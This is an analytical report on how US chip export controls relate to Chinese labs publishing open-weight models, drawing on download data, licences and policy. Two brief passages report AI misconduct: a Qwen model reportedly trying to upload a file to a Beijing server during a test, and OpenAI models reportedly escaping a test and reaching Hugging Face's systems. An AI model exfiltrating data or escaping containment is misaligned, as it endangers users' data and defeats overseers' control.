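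### What else happened in those weeks

DeepSeek published V3 on 26 December 2024, according to the timeline in *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025). That was 24 days after the December controls, within the five-week window. The release gave developers a reason to fork AI repositories that week, whatever BIS had done. Jin and colleagues trimmed the most extreme 1% of the data, which might remove the busiest repositories, but a famous release also draws developers to many related projects, such as the software for running the model.

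The December rule can't have caused the release either. Training V3 took about 57 days, so DeepSeek must have started by the end of October, and it had already published the previous version, V2, in May. R1, which caused much more excitement, came out on 20 January 2025, after the window had closed.

The baseline for the October 2022 controls is also a problem because it fell partly or mostly in China's National Day break of 1 to 7 October, depending on how one counts the weeks. Forking would have risen afterwards anyway as people went back to work. The triple difference would correct for this if the holiday reduced forks of every repository by the same number. However, forks can fall by more at a busy repository than at a quiet one, and LLM repositories may well be busier than average.

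The windows for the two 2022 events also overlap, so the first days of September count both as "after" the CHIPS Act and as "before" the chip controls. The study covers many repositories but only four events. News of a big release reaches the users of hundreds of repositories in the same week, so their forks are not independent evidence. Jin and colleagues calculated the error margins by grouping the data by repository, so the margins are probably too narrow. Running the same calculation on ordinary dates, and again without December 2024, would show how much the result depends on coincidence.

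The effect may still be real despite these problems. It is quite plausible that some Chinese developers heard about the chip controls, worried about losing access to American technology, and looked for models they could run themselves.

But forks measure developers' interest in models, and it is labs that decide whether to publish them. The count includes Chinese programmers who copy the code for Meta's Llama as well as those who copy Qwen, and Jin and colleagues find that Chinese developers used American open models extensively. More forks of Llama in Shanghai would therefore be of very little use in predicting whether Alibaba will publish its next set of weights.

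Jin and colleagues also chart the number of open models that each country released, which bears more directly on whether the controls lead labs to publish their weights. Chinese releases grew quickly after 2022. But as Meinhardt and colleagues recount, OpenAI launched ChatGPT the month after the first chip controls, and Chinese labs rushed to build their own models, many of them starting from Llama. Meta had published Llama in early 2023. Because the controls, ChatGPT and Llama all arrived within about six months, the chart can't show how much the controls contributed to that growth.

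### Papers on doing more with less

A shortage of chips should also encourage research on using fewer of them. Jin and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers on the preprint site arXiv, from 2022 to 2025, for six topics: compressing models, fine-tuning only a small part of a model, faster inference, cheaper training, lower memory use, and running models on phones and other small devices. For each topic they calculated how the gap between the two countries had changed since the quarter before the October 2022 controls:

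(China − US this quarter) − (China − US in the third quarter of 2022)

They report that China's relative emphasis increased on several of these topics, including compression, inference and fine-tuning. This fits Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, which describes Chinese labs turning to better algorithms and engineering because they lack computing power. It attributes that shortage to their smaller budgets as well as the export controls.

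However, Jin and colleagues compare numbers of contributions, and Chinese AI research has grown a lot in every area. Suppose each country starts with 1,000 contributions a quarter, 100 of them on efficiency. If China's total triples and America's doubles, with efficiency staying at a tenth of both, China will have 300 efficiency contributions and America 200, although neither country has changed its emphasis. The count also includes each author separately, so a paper with ten authors at Chinese institutions adds ten to China's total. The share of each country's papers that are about efficiency would be a better measure.

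Labs that make their models more efficient won't necessarily publish the weights, because efficiency also saves money on every answer for a company that sells access to a closed model. But efficient models are particularly attractive to download, since most people who download them have few chips.

### Why the labs say they publish

After Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, one of its developers explained in a blog post why the company had published the weights (translation quoted in Kellogg 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). The developer put reputation first, and thought a closed K2 would have attracted much less attention. Outsiders also improved the software around K2, which Moonshot didn't have enough staff to do itself. Within 24 hours, they had made a version for Apple computers and another that stores each weight in 4 bits. The 4-bit version fills about 500 gigabytes, a quarter of what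 K2 would need at 16 bits.

He considered another reason more important. A company with a closed chatbot can hide several models and many hand-built workflows behind one interface, while people who download weights get only the model, so the model itself has to be good. He didn't mention chips, but a company might rather talk about its high standards than about chips it can't buy.

A lab that publishes its weights can benefit a lot from other people's improvements to its models. Jin and colleagues used scores from a public leaderboard to compare 189 official American and Chinese models with 1,792 versions that other people had modified. The best modified versions often matched or beat the official ones, especially among small models. This comparison probably overstates the benefit, since the best of many attempts will look good partly by luck, and some developers may have trained on the test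 questions. But the lab pays nothing for any real improvements and can copy them.

Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the attention DeepSeek received also showed other start-ups how publishing could help them find investors and talent. Meinhardt and colleagues add that researchers use open releases to gain credibility abroad, and that successful open models put pressure on competitors. Baidu published the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025, although its chief executive had been one of China's loudest advocates of closed models.

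Foreign customers may also distrust a Chinese company with their data, and open weights let them keep the data on their own machines. In an interview for *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026), the Stanford computer scientist James Landay warns that a model might still send users' data home in some way. According to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026), the AI company Cohere said in October 2026 that an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test. But someone running the model can at least disconnect it from the internet, while a customer of Alibaba's own service has to send its data to Alibaba.

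### Using other people's chips

Publishing a model's weights lets other companies serve it when its developer can't, and this is the reason for publishing most closely connected to export controls. Moonshot's Kimi K3, launched on 16 July 2026, is the clearest example. On 19 July, Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions and put all its available computing power into serving existing subscribers, according to *Kimi K3爆火引发“算力荒”，“不着急上市”的杨植麒急了？*, an article on the Chinese business site 钛媒体. It published the weights on 27 July.

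Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at Brookings, told Krywko that publishing its weights lets a lab "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other companies have built. He thinks the chip controls make publishing more attractive to Chinese labs but don't fully explain their openness. Moonshot had already been publishing its main models for a year when the July crisis came, so the crisis did not start the practice.

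Moonshot has also found a way to earn money when other companies run its models on their chips. K2's licence only required very large businesses, those with 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Large-scale users of K3 need a commercial licence, according to *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026), which cites The New York Times. Webster says Moonshot wants a share of the revenue from companies that host its models, and that Alibaba did the same with Qwen 3.8.

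Under these licences, anyone can still download the weights but may have to pay to build a large business on them, so the word "open" is a little less accurate. The licences also complicate the idea that a shortage of chips makes labs more open, since Moonshot tightened its terms in the same month that it ran out of chips. A lab short of computing power needs money to get more, and giving its models away doesn't obviously help it raise that money.

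Moonshot's head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, said that month that the company's commitment to open models would not change. *月之暗面回應三大爭議*, in the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報財經新聞, reports that Moonshot's largest source of revenue was sales through its API, which lets other companies' software use the model. Huang argued that open and closed models suit different customers, because some want to modify a model and run it privately while others just want a reliable service. On this view, Moonshot loses relatively few sales by publishing its weights. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison, so most companies couldn't easily run it themselves anyway.

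### What the Chinese government wants

Chinese officials encouraged open technology long before the United States restricted AI chips. Jin and colleagues trace the policy to the 2015 "Internet Plus" strategy, and Meinhardt and colleagues find support for open-source AI in the national AI plan of 2017. The 14th Five-Year Plan, which began in 2021, made open source part of China's national digital strategy. The chip controls therefore can't have started the policy, though they may have strengthened it. The 13th and 14th Five-Year Plans also call for technological self-reliance, and models that run on Chinese-owned machines help to provide it.

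The 2025 "AI Plus" policy went further, calling for a thriving open-source ecosystem and encouraging academic institutions to count open-source work alongside publications when judging researchers. The government also uses openness in its diplomacy, offering poorer countries shared technology and contrasting this with American export controls. The controls make that contrast more effective, so even if they gave the labs no reason to publish their weights, they may give Beijing a reason to keep the models open.

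Official approval explains little about particular labs. Meinhardt and colleagues find that DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state support, and that China's premier invited its founder to a meeting only after V3 attracted attention. The government has mostly tried to create good conditions for open models, though some local authorities now fund them and others help publicize them. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) promoted K3 two days after its launch.

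Beijing is also considering restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including open ones. The commerce ministry led meetings on this with Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu and others in June and early July 2026. The restrictions might apply only to future models and might never come into force, according to the Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system in which developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay private or inside China.

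Later in July, Xi Jinping called for more "open source and openness". Webster thinks officials haven't settled how to balance openness with security and control, though some people took Xi's call as a decision in favour of open models. Webster notes that the phrase dates from 2017 and that Xi also asked for security and control in the same speech.

Caixin's *Kimi K3之后* (2026), a commentary by Hou Hong, suggests that China could compromise by using pricing to discourage the spread of open models instead of banning their release abroad. Moonshot was already doing this by charging more through outside channels. If officials favored this approach, models might remain available for download but become more expensive to use commercially.

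### Companies that changed course

If labs published their weights mainly because they lacked chips, companies short of chips would usually publish and those with plenty rarely would. That pattern roughly holds within China. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, which have no large cloud business of their own, publish their main models, while ByteDance, which has far more computing power, mostly doesn't.

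Alibaba has gone back and forth on publishing weights. It sold the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only as a service. Webster attributes this to Alibaba's cloud business, which has the infrastructure to serve customers and can sell them other things once they sign up. On 3 August 2026, Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max and promised to publish the weights the following week (Zhang 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*). On 16 November, it launched Qwen4-Max and kept the weights closed.

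Both of these models have 2.4 trillion parameters, and Alibaba released them fifteen weeks apart. Its chip supply is very unlikely to have improved enough in that time to explain the change. If anything, the supply was about to get worse, since the November rule on remote access took effect three days after the Qwen4-Max launch. Alibaba may have wanted more revenue, worried about misuse after the Cohere report, or learned something from its meetings with the commerce ministry. Keeping the model closed didn't let it raise prices, at least at first. Qwen4-Max cost $1.50 per million input tokens, compared with $2 for overseas users of Qwen3.8-Max.

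American companies face no export controls on their chips, yet some have moved towards open models and others away from them. Meta did more than anyone to popularise open-weight language models with Llama, but Bloomberg reported its "pivot from open source to money-making AI model" in a December 2025 headline cited by the investor Tunguz. OpenAI and Google publish some models but keep their best ones closed. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, published its first model in July 2026.

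| Company | Change | Chip supply at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Closed to open, June 2025 | H20 ban in force |
| Meta | Away from open models, late 2025 | No US restriction |
| Thinking Machines | Open from its first model, July 2026 | No US restriction |
| Moonshot | Still open, with a stricter licence, July 2026 | Too few chips to serve new subscribers |
| Alibaba | Open to closed, August to November 2026 | About to lose some rented chips |

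Only Baidu's change clearly fits the theory that scarcity leads to openness, and Meinhardt and colleagues explain that one by competition.

Competitive position seems to explain more than the controls do. Start-ups and companies behind the leaders publish their weights to get noticed, while the leaders could lose customers by doing so. Mistral, which has fairly free access to Nvidia's chips, also publishes strong models. The controls may still contribute by helping to keep Chinese labs behind, where they have more reason to publish. But that effect would build over years, so a study of five-week windows would probably miss it.

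Commercial interests also affect what companies say about openness. According to Caixin's *开闭源之争再起* (2026), OpenAI and Google signed a letter supporting open models after K3 came out, while Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, declined. Jensen Huang organised the letter, and his company, Nvidia, sells chips to people who run open models.

### How more chips could change the decision

A military-only rule could either help or hurt open models. The simpler prediction is that Chinese labs would use the extra chips to train better models and keep publishing them. Publishing would still help their reputation and recruitment, officials would still encourage it, and the models would be more useful to everyone who downloads them.

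The other prediction follows from the sales a lab loses by publishing. Suppose customers want 100 units of a lab's service but it has chips for only 40. If it publishes the weights and half of the customers move to other hosts, 50 units of demand remain, so it still sells all 40 and loses no sales. If the lab instead had enough chips to serve all 100, it would sell 100 units by staying closed and only 50 by publishing, so the extra chips make publishing costly.

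The example leaves out price competition. Other hosts can push down the price of the 40 units, so publishing may be costly even when chips are scarce. It also leaves out licence fees, which would reduce the lab's loss. If hosts pay the lab a fifth of what they earn, it gets back the equivalent of 10 of the 50 units it lost. An open model may also attract customers who would never have tried a closed one, in which case the lab could lose very little.

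The prediction that labs would close their models seems most likely to hold for the big internet companies, which would probably buy most of the new chips and already have cloud services to sell. Alibaba closed its flagship model even without the controls being relaxed, so extra chips might just make it less likely to reverse that decision. Moonshot and Zhipu would gain fewer chips and need publicity more, so they might well stay open while asking the companies that host their models for more money.

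More chips could also affect whether Beijing allows open releases. Webster suggests that officials tolerate them partly because Chinese models are about six months behind. If a new capability is dangerous, Americans will probably discover it first, and China will have time to stop its own labs from publishing anything similar. A narrower American rule that helped Chinese labs catch up would shorten that time. Officials might then become more cautious about publication just as the models became more worth publishing. They could also require more safety training.

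A lab with more chips can also publish later. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Moonshot began selling the model on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. The model was then only three points behind the best American model in the Artificial Analysis ranking. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on 5 November that the weights were out. Moonshot had taken 11 days to release the weights of K3.

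A delay of less than two weeks gives a lab little time to earn money as the only seller. If Moonshot had enough chips to serve everyone who wanted the model, it could profitably wait three months before publishing the weights. Even if those chips had also let it finish the model two months sooner, people who download the weights would get them about two and a half weeks later than they do now.

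## Who builds on open models, and how the rules reach other countries

If Chinese labs published their models later, or stopped publishing them, the harm would depend on how many developers use those models and how easily they could switch. Chinese models lead on all the usual measures of open-model use. But the most popular ones are small and need few chips to train, so American chip policy affects them less than it affects the flagship models.

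### Counting downloads and use

Most of the data comes from Hugging Face, an American company whose website hosts more than 3 million public models. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that Chinese models had made up 41% of downloads over the past year, more than any other country's. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) used the company's internal records, which start in June 2020 and leave out duplicate downloads. The study found that Chinese models made up 44% of downloads of popular new models and American models 28%, according to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*.

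For *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 well-known language models. They also counted derived models, which are modified versions of published ones, and used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from customers' software to many companies' models. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* gives newer OpenRouter figures.

| Measure | Chinese share | What it leaves out |
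|---|---|---|
| Downloads in the year to March 2026 (Hugging Face) | 41% | Copies from other sites or within a company |
| Downloads of popular new models (Longpre and colleagues) | 44% | Older models still in use |
| Downloads of major language models, November 2023 to March 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | 56% | Individuals' models, and labs outside China, the US and Europe |
| New derived models, February 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | 70% | Modifications that companies keep private |
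| Open-model tokens on OpenRouter, January 2026 (Lambert and Brand) | 73% | Closed models, and open ones outside the monthly top ten |
| All tokens on OpenRouter, late November 2026 (Yicai Global) | At least 53% | Customers who buy directly from a developer |

Download counts are weak evidence of use. Hugging Face's public count includes any request for a model's files, so a test program that fetches the same small model every hour can add 24 downloads a day, while a bank that downloads a model once and serves it to 50,000 employees adds one. Many Chinese developers also use other sites, such as ModelScope, whose downloads are not counted.

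Estimates of Qwen's downloads differ widely. Lambert and Brand count 942 million from late 2023 to March 2026. Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google*, cites an August Hugging Face report of over 3 billion downloads in six months. That averages over 500 million a month, more than three times Lambert and Brand's figure for February. Fast growth may explain some of the gap, but Lambert and Brand also exclude many kinds of model and filtered suspicious spikes out of their older data. Qwen's lead over Google and Meta is more reliable than the totals, since Google had only 418 million downloads in the August report and Meta had 227 million.

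Derived models are also hard to count. In March, Hugging Face put the number of models built on Qwen at more than 113,000, or more than 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. The Qwen team puts the number above 300,000, according to Zhang.

Individuals also blur the national shares. Hugging Face says that developers with no company or institution behind them rose to 39% of all downloads in 2025. Many of them redistribute compressed or modified versions of a lab's model, so some of those downloads are really of Chinese models too. (The 39% and China's 41% can hardly be shares of the same total, because they would leave only 20% for the United States, Europe and everybody else.)

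OpenRouter's figures are closer to actual use, since they count the tokens that models process. The six Chinese models in its top nine handled 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November. But its customers are mostly developers who compare prices, and one developer running AI agents all day can use more tokens than thousands of people asking occasional questions. The national totals also seem incomplete. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* attributed 61.2 trillion of the 127 trillion tokens in one week of September to Chinese models and 21.8 trillion to American ones. Models from other countries can't account for all of the remaining third, so the national totals presumably cover only the leading models.

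Open models have a smaller share elsewhere. On Vercel, a platform for web developers, open models from all countries combined handled nearly a third of AI requests in June 2026, according to 龙, in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. Researchers rely on them more. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), which summarises Hugging Face's autumn report, says that at the latest editions of three big AI conferences, three times as many papers used only open-weight models as used only closed ones.

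Price explains much of the demand for open models. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 solved 69% of tasks at an average cost of $3.99, while Claude Fable 5 solved 70% at $13.41. Customers with harder problems have less reason to switch to open models. On a test of scientific work, for example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63%.

### Small models need few chips

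Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date, and those with over 100 billion account for 1%. These figures, from the company's summer report as summarised in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, include simple tools such as text classifiers. Even among language models alone, Lambert and Brand find that about three-quarters of downloads are of models with under 10 billion parameters.

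Qwen leads because Alibaba publishes so many small models. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all models from Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot, Mistral, Nvidia and OpenAI combined.

Models of this size are cheap to train. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, so the version with 8 billion parameters needed roughly:

6 × 8 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations

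This would take a little over two months on 760 H100s running at 40% of peak speed. That is about the most H100s that a data centre abroad can now provide to a Chinese company without a licence. Under almost any version of the export controls, Alibaba could therefore keep training the kind of model that most people download.

The controls could still affect small models indirectly. Labs often make a small model by distilling a large one, as Alibaba did for Qwen3, so a worse large model eventually leads to worse small ones. Large models also matter more on OpenRouter, where customers pay by the token and don't need their own hardware. DeepSeek, which mostly publishes large models, handled 31% of the open-model tokens there in January and held the top two places in November. Its customers would notice a change in Chinese chip supply sooner than people who run an 8-billion-parameter model on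 a laptop.

### Who else publishes strong models

American labs published few large open models in the first seven months of 2026. According to 华尔街见闻, the largest original American release had fewer than 130 billion parameters in five of those months, while the largest Chinese release each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion. The American exceptions were Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion, and Thinking Machines' Inkling, with 952 billion. Arcee AI also trained its own large model, Trinity-Large.

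Most of the other American open models with over 100 billion parameters were fine-tuned, compressed, or chip-specific versions of Chinese models. Conversion takes little work compared with training, so the count is better evidence of which original models Americans find useful than of what American labs could build.

Thinking Machines, Mistral, Meta, Nvidia and the American start-up Reflection released more Western models in the autumn, according to 凤凰网. Meta had turned away from open models in late 2025, but it has partly returned to them with Muse-Glimmer-30B, which has a permissive licence. By the end of November, Muse-Glimmer-30B had 1.25 million downloads and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had 2.44 million.

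American models do better when compared with others of their own size. Lambert and Brand's Relative Adoption Metric compares a model's downloads with a target for popular models of similar size and age. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reached about 17 to 20 times their target, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 fell well below theirs. Developers evidently choose good American open models when they are available.

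Several governments support national models. In 2025 South Korea picked LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and Upstage to build competitive ones, and in February 2026 three Korean models were trending on Hugging Face at the same time. Switzerland has a similar public programme. In Abu Dhabi, the Technology Innovation Institute has published its Falcon models since 2023. Another Abu Dhabi group, from the university MBZUAI and the company G42, built its 2025 reasoning model K2 Think on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Hugging Face finds that models typically get the most use in the region that produced them, partly because of language. Korean models would therefore probably replace Chinese ones more easily in Korea than in Brazil.

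A developer who could no longer get new Chinese models would have decent alternatives at small and medium sizes, and a handful at the largest. Nvidia looks like the most dependable publisher of these alternatives, because it earns its money from the chips that models run on. Hugging Face's summer report describes Nvidia's and AMD's models as partly a showcase for their hardware.

### Chip rules for other countries

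American chip rules also affect developers who have no connection to China. The November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS also restored earlier requirements for several groups of countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, would have put all of these countries in a middle tier with fixed quotas. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* calculated the standard quota at 49,901 H100s per country through 2027, with orders of up to about 1,700 exempt. CSIS warned in early 2025 that middle-tier countries might turn to open models and together build AI tools that were good enough and did not depend on Washington. China, as the largest publisher of open models, would then become their natural leader.

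Many developers in these countries do build on existing open models, but chip controls are probably not the main reason, because adapting a model costs so much less than training one. Suppose a university in Jakarta wants to improve a 27-billion-parameter model, the size of Alibaba's popular Qwen3.8-27B, with 1 billion tokens of Indonesian text:

6 × 27 billion × 1 billion ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations

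One server with eight H100s could do this in about 14 hours. Training the same model from scratch on 10 trillion tokens would take 10,000 times as much computation, or 16 years on that server. Few universities would train from scratch even if they could buy chips freely.

Singapore's experience supports this. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, trained its first SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages from scratch in 2023. It built later versions on Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and, in 2025, Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore did not need American licences for chips in those years. American developers, who face no chip restrictions, also adapt Chinese models.

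The November rule is weeks old, so it is too early to see any response from local developers. The rule may change who owns the chips in these countries more than what people can do with them. An Indonesian company that can't get a licence can still rent from an American cloud provider, which is enough to adapt a model. The rule would be a bigger obstacle for a national lab that wanted its own cluster of several thousand chips, or that wanted to keep sensitive data away from American companies.

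### What a military-only rule would change for them

BIS gave the risk of diversion as its reason for requiring licences for these five countries. A military-only rule for China would remove most of that risk, since most Chinese buyers could buy chips legally and would not need smuggled ones. The Chinese army could still try to buy through Malaysia, but buying from a reseller inside China would be easier.

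Some reasons to keep the five-country requirement would remain. Russia, Iran and other embargoed countries would still want chips, though probably far fewer than China does. Chinese companies might still smuggle chips past their own customs if Beijing kept limiting imports, but BIS would have no reason to prevent that. American companies, which are exempt from the requirement, might also lobby to keep their advantage over local competitors. Changing the rule for China would not automatically repeal the requirement, so BIS would have to do that separately.

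Malaysia probably has the most to gain. CSIS cited projections that the country's data centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, with ByteDance leasing 628 megawatts, or 18% of the total. The November rule puts this business at risk.

Developers outside China might find chips slightly scarcer. Unrestricted civilian sales to China could take about 0.9 to 2.2 million H100 equivalents a year, or 4% to 10% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. A small lab in Brazil would no longer need a licence, but it would have to compete for chips with Chinese companies such as Tencent.

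### Nvidia's software and Huawei's

Nvidia argues that selling chips to China keeps the world's developers on American technology. The argument depends on how hard it is to move between Nvidia's software and Huawei's.

Most AI programmers write in a framework such as PyTorch, which uses ready-made routines called kernels for the heavy arithmetic. On Nvidia's chips these kernels run on CUDA, which Nvidia and outside programmers have been improving for almost 20 years. Huawei's equivalent is CANN. To move a model from CUDA to CANN, a developer has to find or write a Huawei version of every kernel the model uses, check that the results match, and tune the code so the chips don't sit idle. Somebody has usually done most of this for models with a standard design, but a lab with a new design has to do it itself.

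There seems to be no good public estimate of what switching from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's costs. Huawei trained Pangu Ultra MoE on its own chips almost as efficiently as DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's, so the software need not waste much computing power once it works. Getting it to work is probably the hard part, as DeepSeek's failure to train R2 on Huawei's chips suggests. A lab that releases a major model every six months can't easily spend two of those months rewriting kernels.

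It is much easier to switch chips for running a finished model, because the weights are numbers and contain no CUDA code. Hugging Face says most open models are optimised for Nvidia's chips, but Chinese labs increasingly release theirs with explicit support for Chinese chips too.

Nvidia no longer dominates China's AI chip market as a whole. *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (TechNode, 2026) gives estimates by the research firm IDC for the first half of 2026. Very few licensed H200s had arrived by then, so Nvidia's 34% presumably includes chips that came in some other way. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese chips together made up more than half the market by July, though labs still preferred Nvidia for training their most advanced models.

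Training hardware worldwide has changed much less. According to 凤凰网, developers trained 41.6% of the leading models on Hugging Face on Nvidia hardware, up slightly from 40.8% in June. About half of the leading models come with no information about hardware, so among the rest Nvidia's share is over 80%:

41.6 ÷ 50 ≈ 83%

The true figure could be higher or lower. A Chinese lab using smuggled Nvidia chips has a reason not to disclose it, while one that trained on Huawei chips would probably want to advertise it.

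Renewed Nvidia sales would encourage Chinese labs to keep using CUDA mainly for training, where they already prefer it. The sales would have less effect on inference, because Beijing steers that work towards domestic chips whatever Washington allows. Chinese labs would continue to support both CUDA and domestic chips, as many do now.

Developers outside China would probably stay with Nvidia for some years in any case. They already own its chips, so a Chinese lab that wants foreign users has to make its models run on them. Nvidia also does some of this work itself. It and AMD each put more than 200 new model repositories on Hugging Face in the first seven months of 2026, many of them tuned for their own hardware. Huawei is also too short of memory to export many chips.

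Nvidia's argument is stronger over a longer period. If Chinese labs did all their training on Huawei's chips, they would write their best kernels for those chips first, and users of Nvidia hardware might have to wait for a version that ran well on theirs. The wait would be short for a popular model, since outsiders adapted Kimi K2 to Apple computers within a day. It could be longer for a model that was obscure or had an unusual design. By the time this mattered, Huawei might also have chips to export.

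Buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia another way to maintain ties with developers. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, announced in September that the company had agreed to buy the site for $12.9 billion, and promised that it would stay open to models from every developer and to other companies' chips. 钛媒体's *英伟达129亿美元买下Hugging Face* describes developers' worries and argues that the purchase increases the risks for Chinese open models. But Hugging Face was already subject to American law, so Washington could restrict what it hosts regardless of who owns it.

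### Restrictions on the models themselves

Governments can also restrict models directly, which could affect developers more than anything BIS does about chips. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity?* that Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Companies and government bodies in allied countries lost access without warning or compensation. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

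Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that countries without a leading lab should assume they could lose access to foreign AI overnight. Almost none of these countries can train leading models of their own, so they recommend running models on national hardware, keeping open-weight models as a hedge, and negotiating guarantees of access. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, makes a similar case for governments generally, arguing that no supplier can take back weights a government already holds.

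This is a good reason to want open weights, but there is little evidence that the June order caused a rush towards them. By late November, Chinese models had led OpenRouter's weekly ranking for 30 weeks in a row, so the run began around the start of May, more than a month before the order. Chinese traffic there grew by about 80% between mid-September and late November, but total traffic also grew by 65%, and low prices could explain both. Governments also buy slowly, and few would buy through OpenRouter.

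Open weights are an imperfect hedge too. A saved copy does not improve, and Hugging Face finds that developers' engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average. A country that wants a current model still depends on a lab in China or the United States to publish the next one. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the hedge as more capable than people commonly assume, but also more exposed to politics.

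American politics is one source of that exposure. Washington was considering a ban on Chinese open models in July 2026, when Jensen Huang organised the letter supporting open models. James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, notes that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. They included chipmakers, cloud operators, software and security firms, and venture funds, all of which could profit from cheap models that run anywhere. OpenAI and Google were not on the list on 24 July and presumably joined later.

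A ban on Chinese models would be awkward for many American companies. Airbnb, for example, runs Qwen for customer support. The law would also have to settle whether an American model built from Chinese weights counts as Chinese. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate a break-in by American ones. In that incident, in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and reached Hugging Face's systems.

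A ban on Chinese models would also be difficult to enforce, because anyone could still copy the files. When the Biden administration considered export controls on American models in 2024, CEPA noted that courts might treat computer code as protected speech and that officials would struggle to stop files from crossing borders. Critics of the plan pointed to encryption software, whose export the United States restricted until the Clinton administration loosened the rules in 1996. Another agency of the Commerce Department advised in July 2024 against restricting open weights for the time being.

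A U.S. ban on Chinese models would have an effect even if some people evaded it, because large companies would obey it. It could also affect users abroad if it stopped American websites from hosting Chinese weights, though those users could download the same files from ModelScope. If the United States sold Chinese labs more chips while banning their models at home, developers in other countries would get better models that law-abiding American companies could not use.

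## The argument that controls only buy time

Critics often say that chip controls only buy time, and many supporters agree. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American technology think tank, told The Cipher Brief that controls buy time and that "the question is what we do with that time". But critics are usually making three claims: that controls can delay Chinese AI but not stop it, that they shorten the delay by pushing China to make its own chips, and that a lead of a few months isn't worth much. One could accept any of these claims without accepting the others.

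A military-only rule would shorten the delay that export controls create. How much that matters depends on how long the delay would otherwise be and what people would do with the time.

### How long a chip shortage delays a lab

James Sanders of CNAS told The Cipher Brief that extending what AI can do takes ever more computing power, but reaching any given level of capability takes less each year. A lab with few chips can therefore do what the leader did, but later.

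A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much later. A lab that halves the computation a model needs gains as much as one that doubles its chips, so researchers multiply computing power by the efficiency of the methods and call the result "effective compute". Suppose the leader's effective compute grows *g*-fold each year. A follower has equally good methods and the same growth rate, but only 1/*k* of the computing power. It reaches the leader's present level after *t* years, when its growth has made up the difference:

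*g*^*t* = *k*, so *t* = ln *k* ÷ ln *g*

A plausible value for *g* is 24, if computing power grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold. Epoch AI's estimates give some support for the fourfold figure. Training Grok 4 took about 24 times as much computation as training GPT-4 had 28 months earlier, or growth of 3.9-fold a year. But the Grok 4 estimate is speculative, and GPT-5 used far less.

Efficiency is harder to measure. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites two falls in cost that imply very different annual rates of improvement. Training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 in 2022, a 3.2-fold drop per year. The price of running a model of fixed ability fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, or about 19-fold per year. Both figures include the effect of cheaper chips, so they overstate the gains from better methods. An estimate of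 sixfold per year is between the two, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

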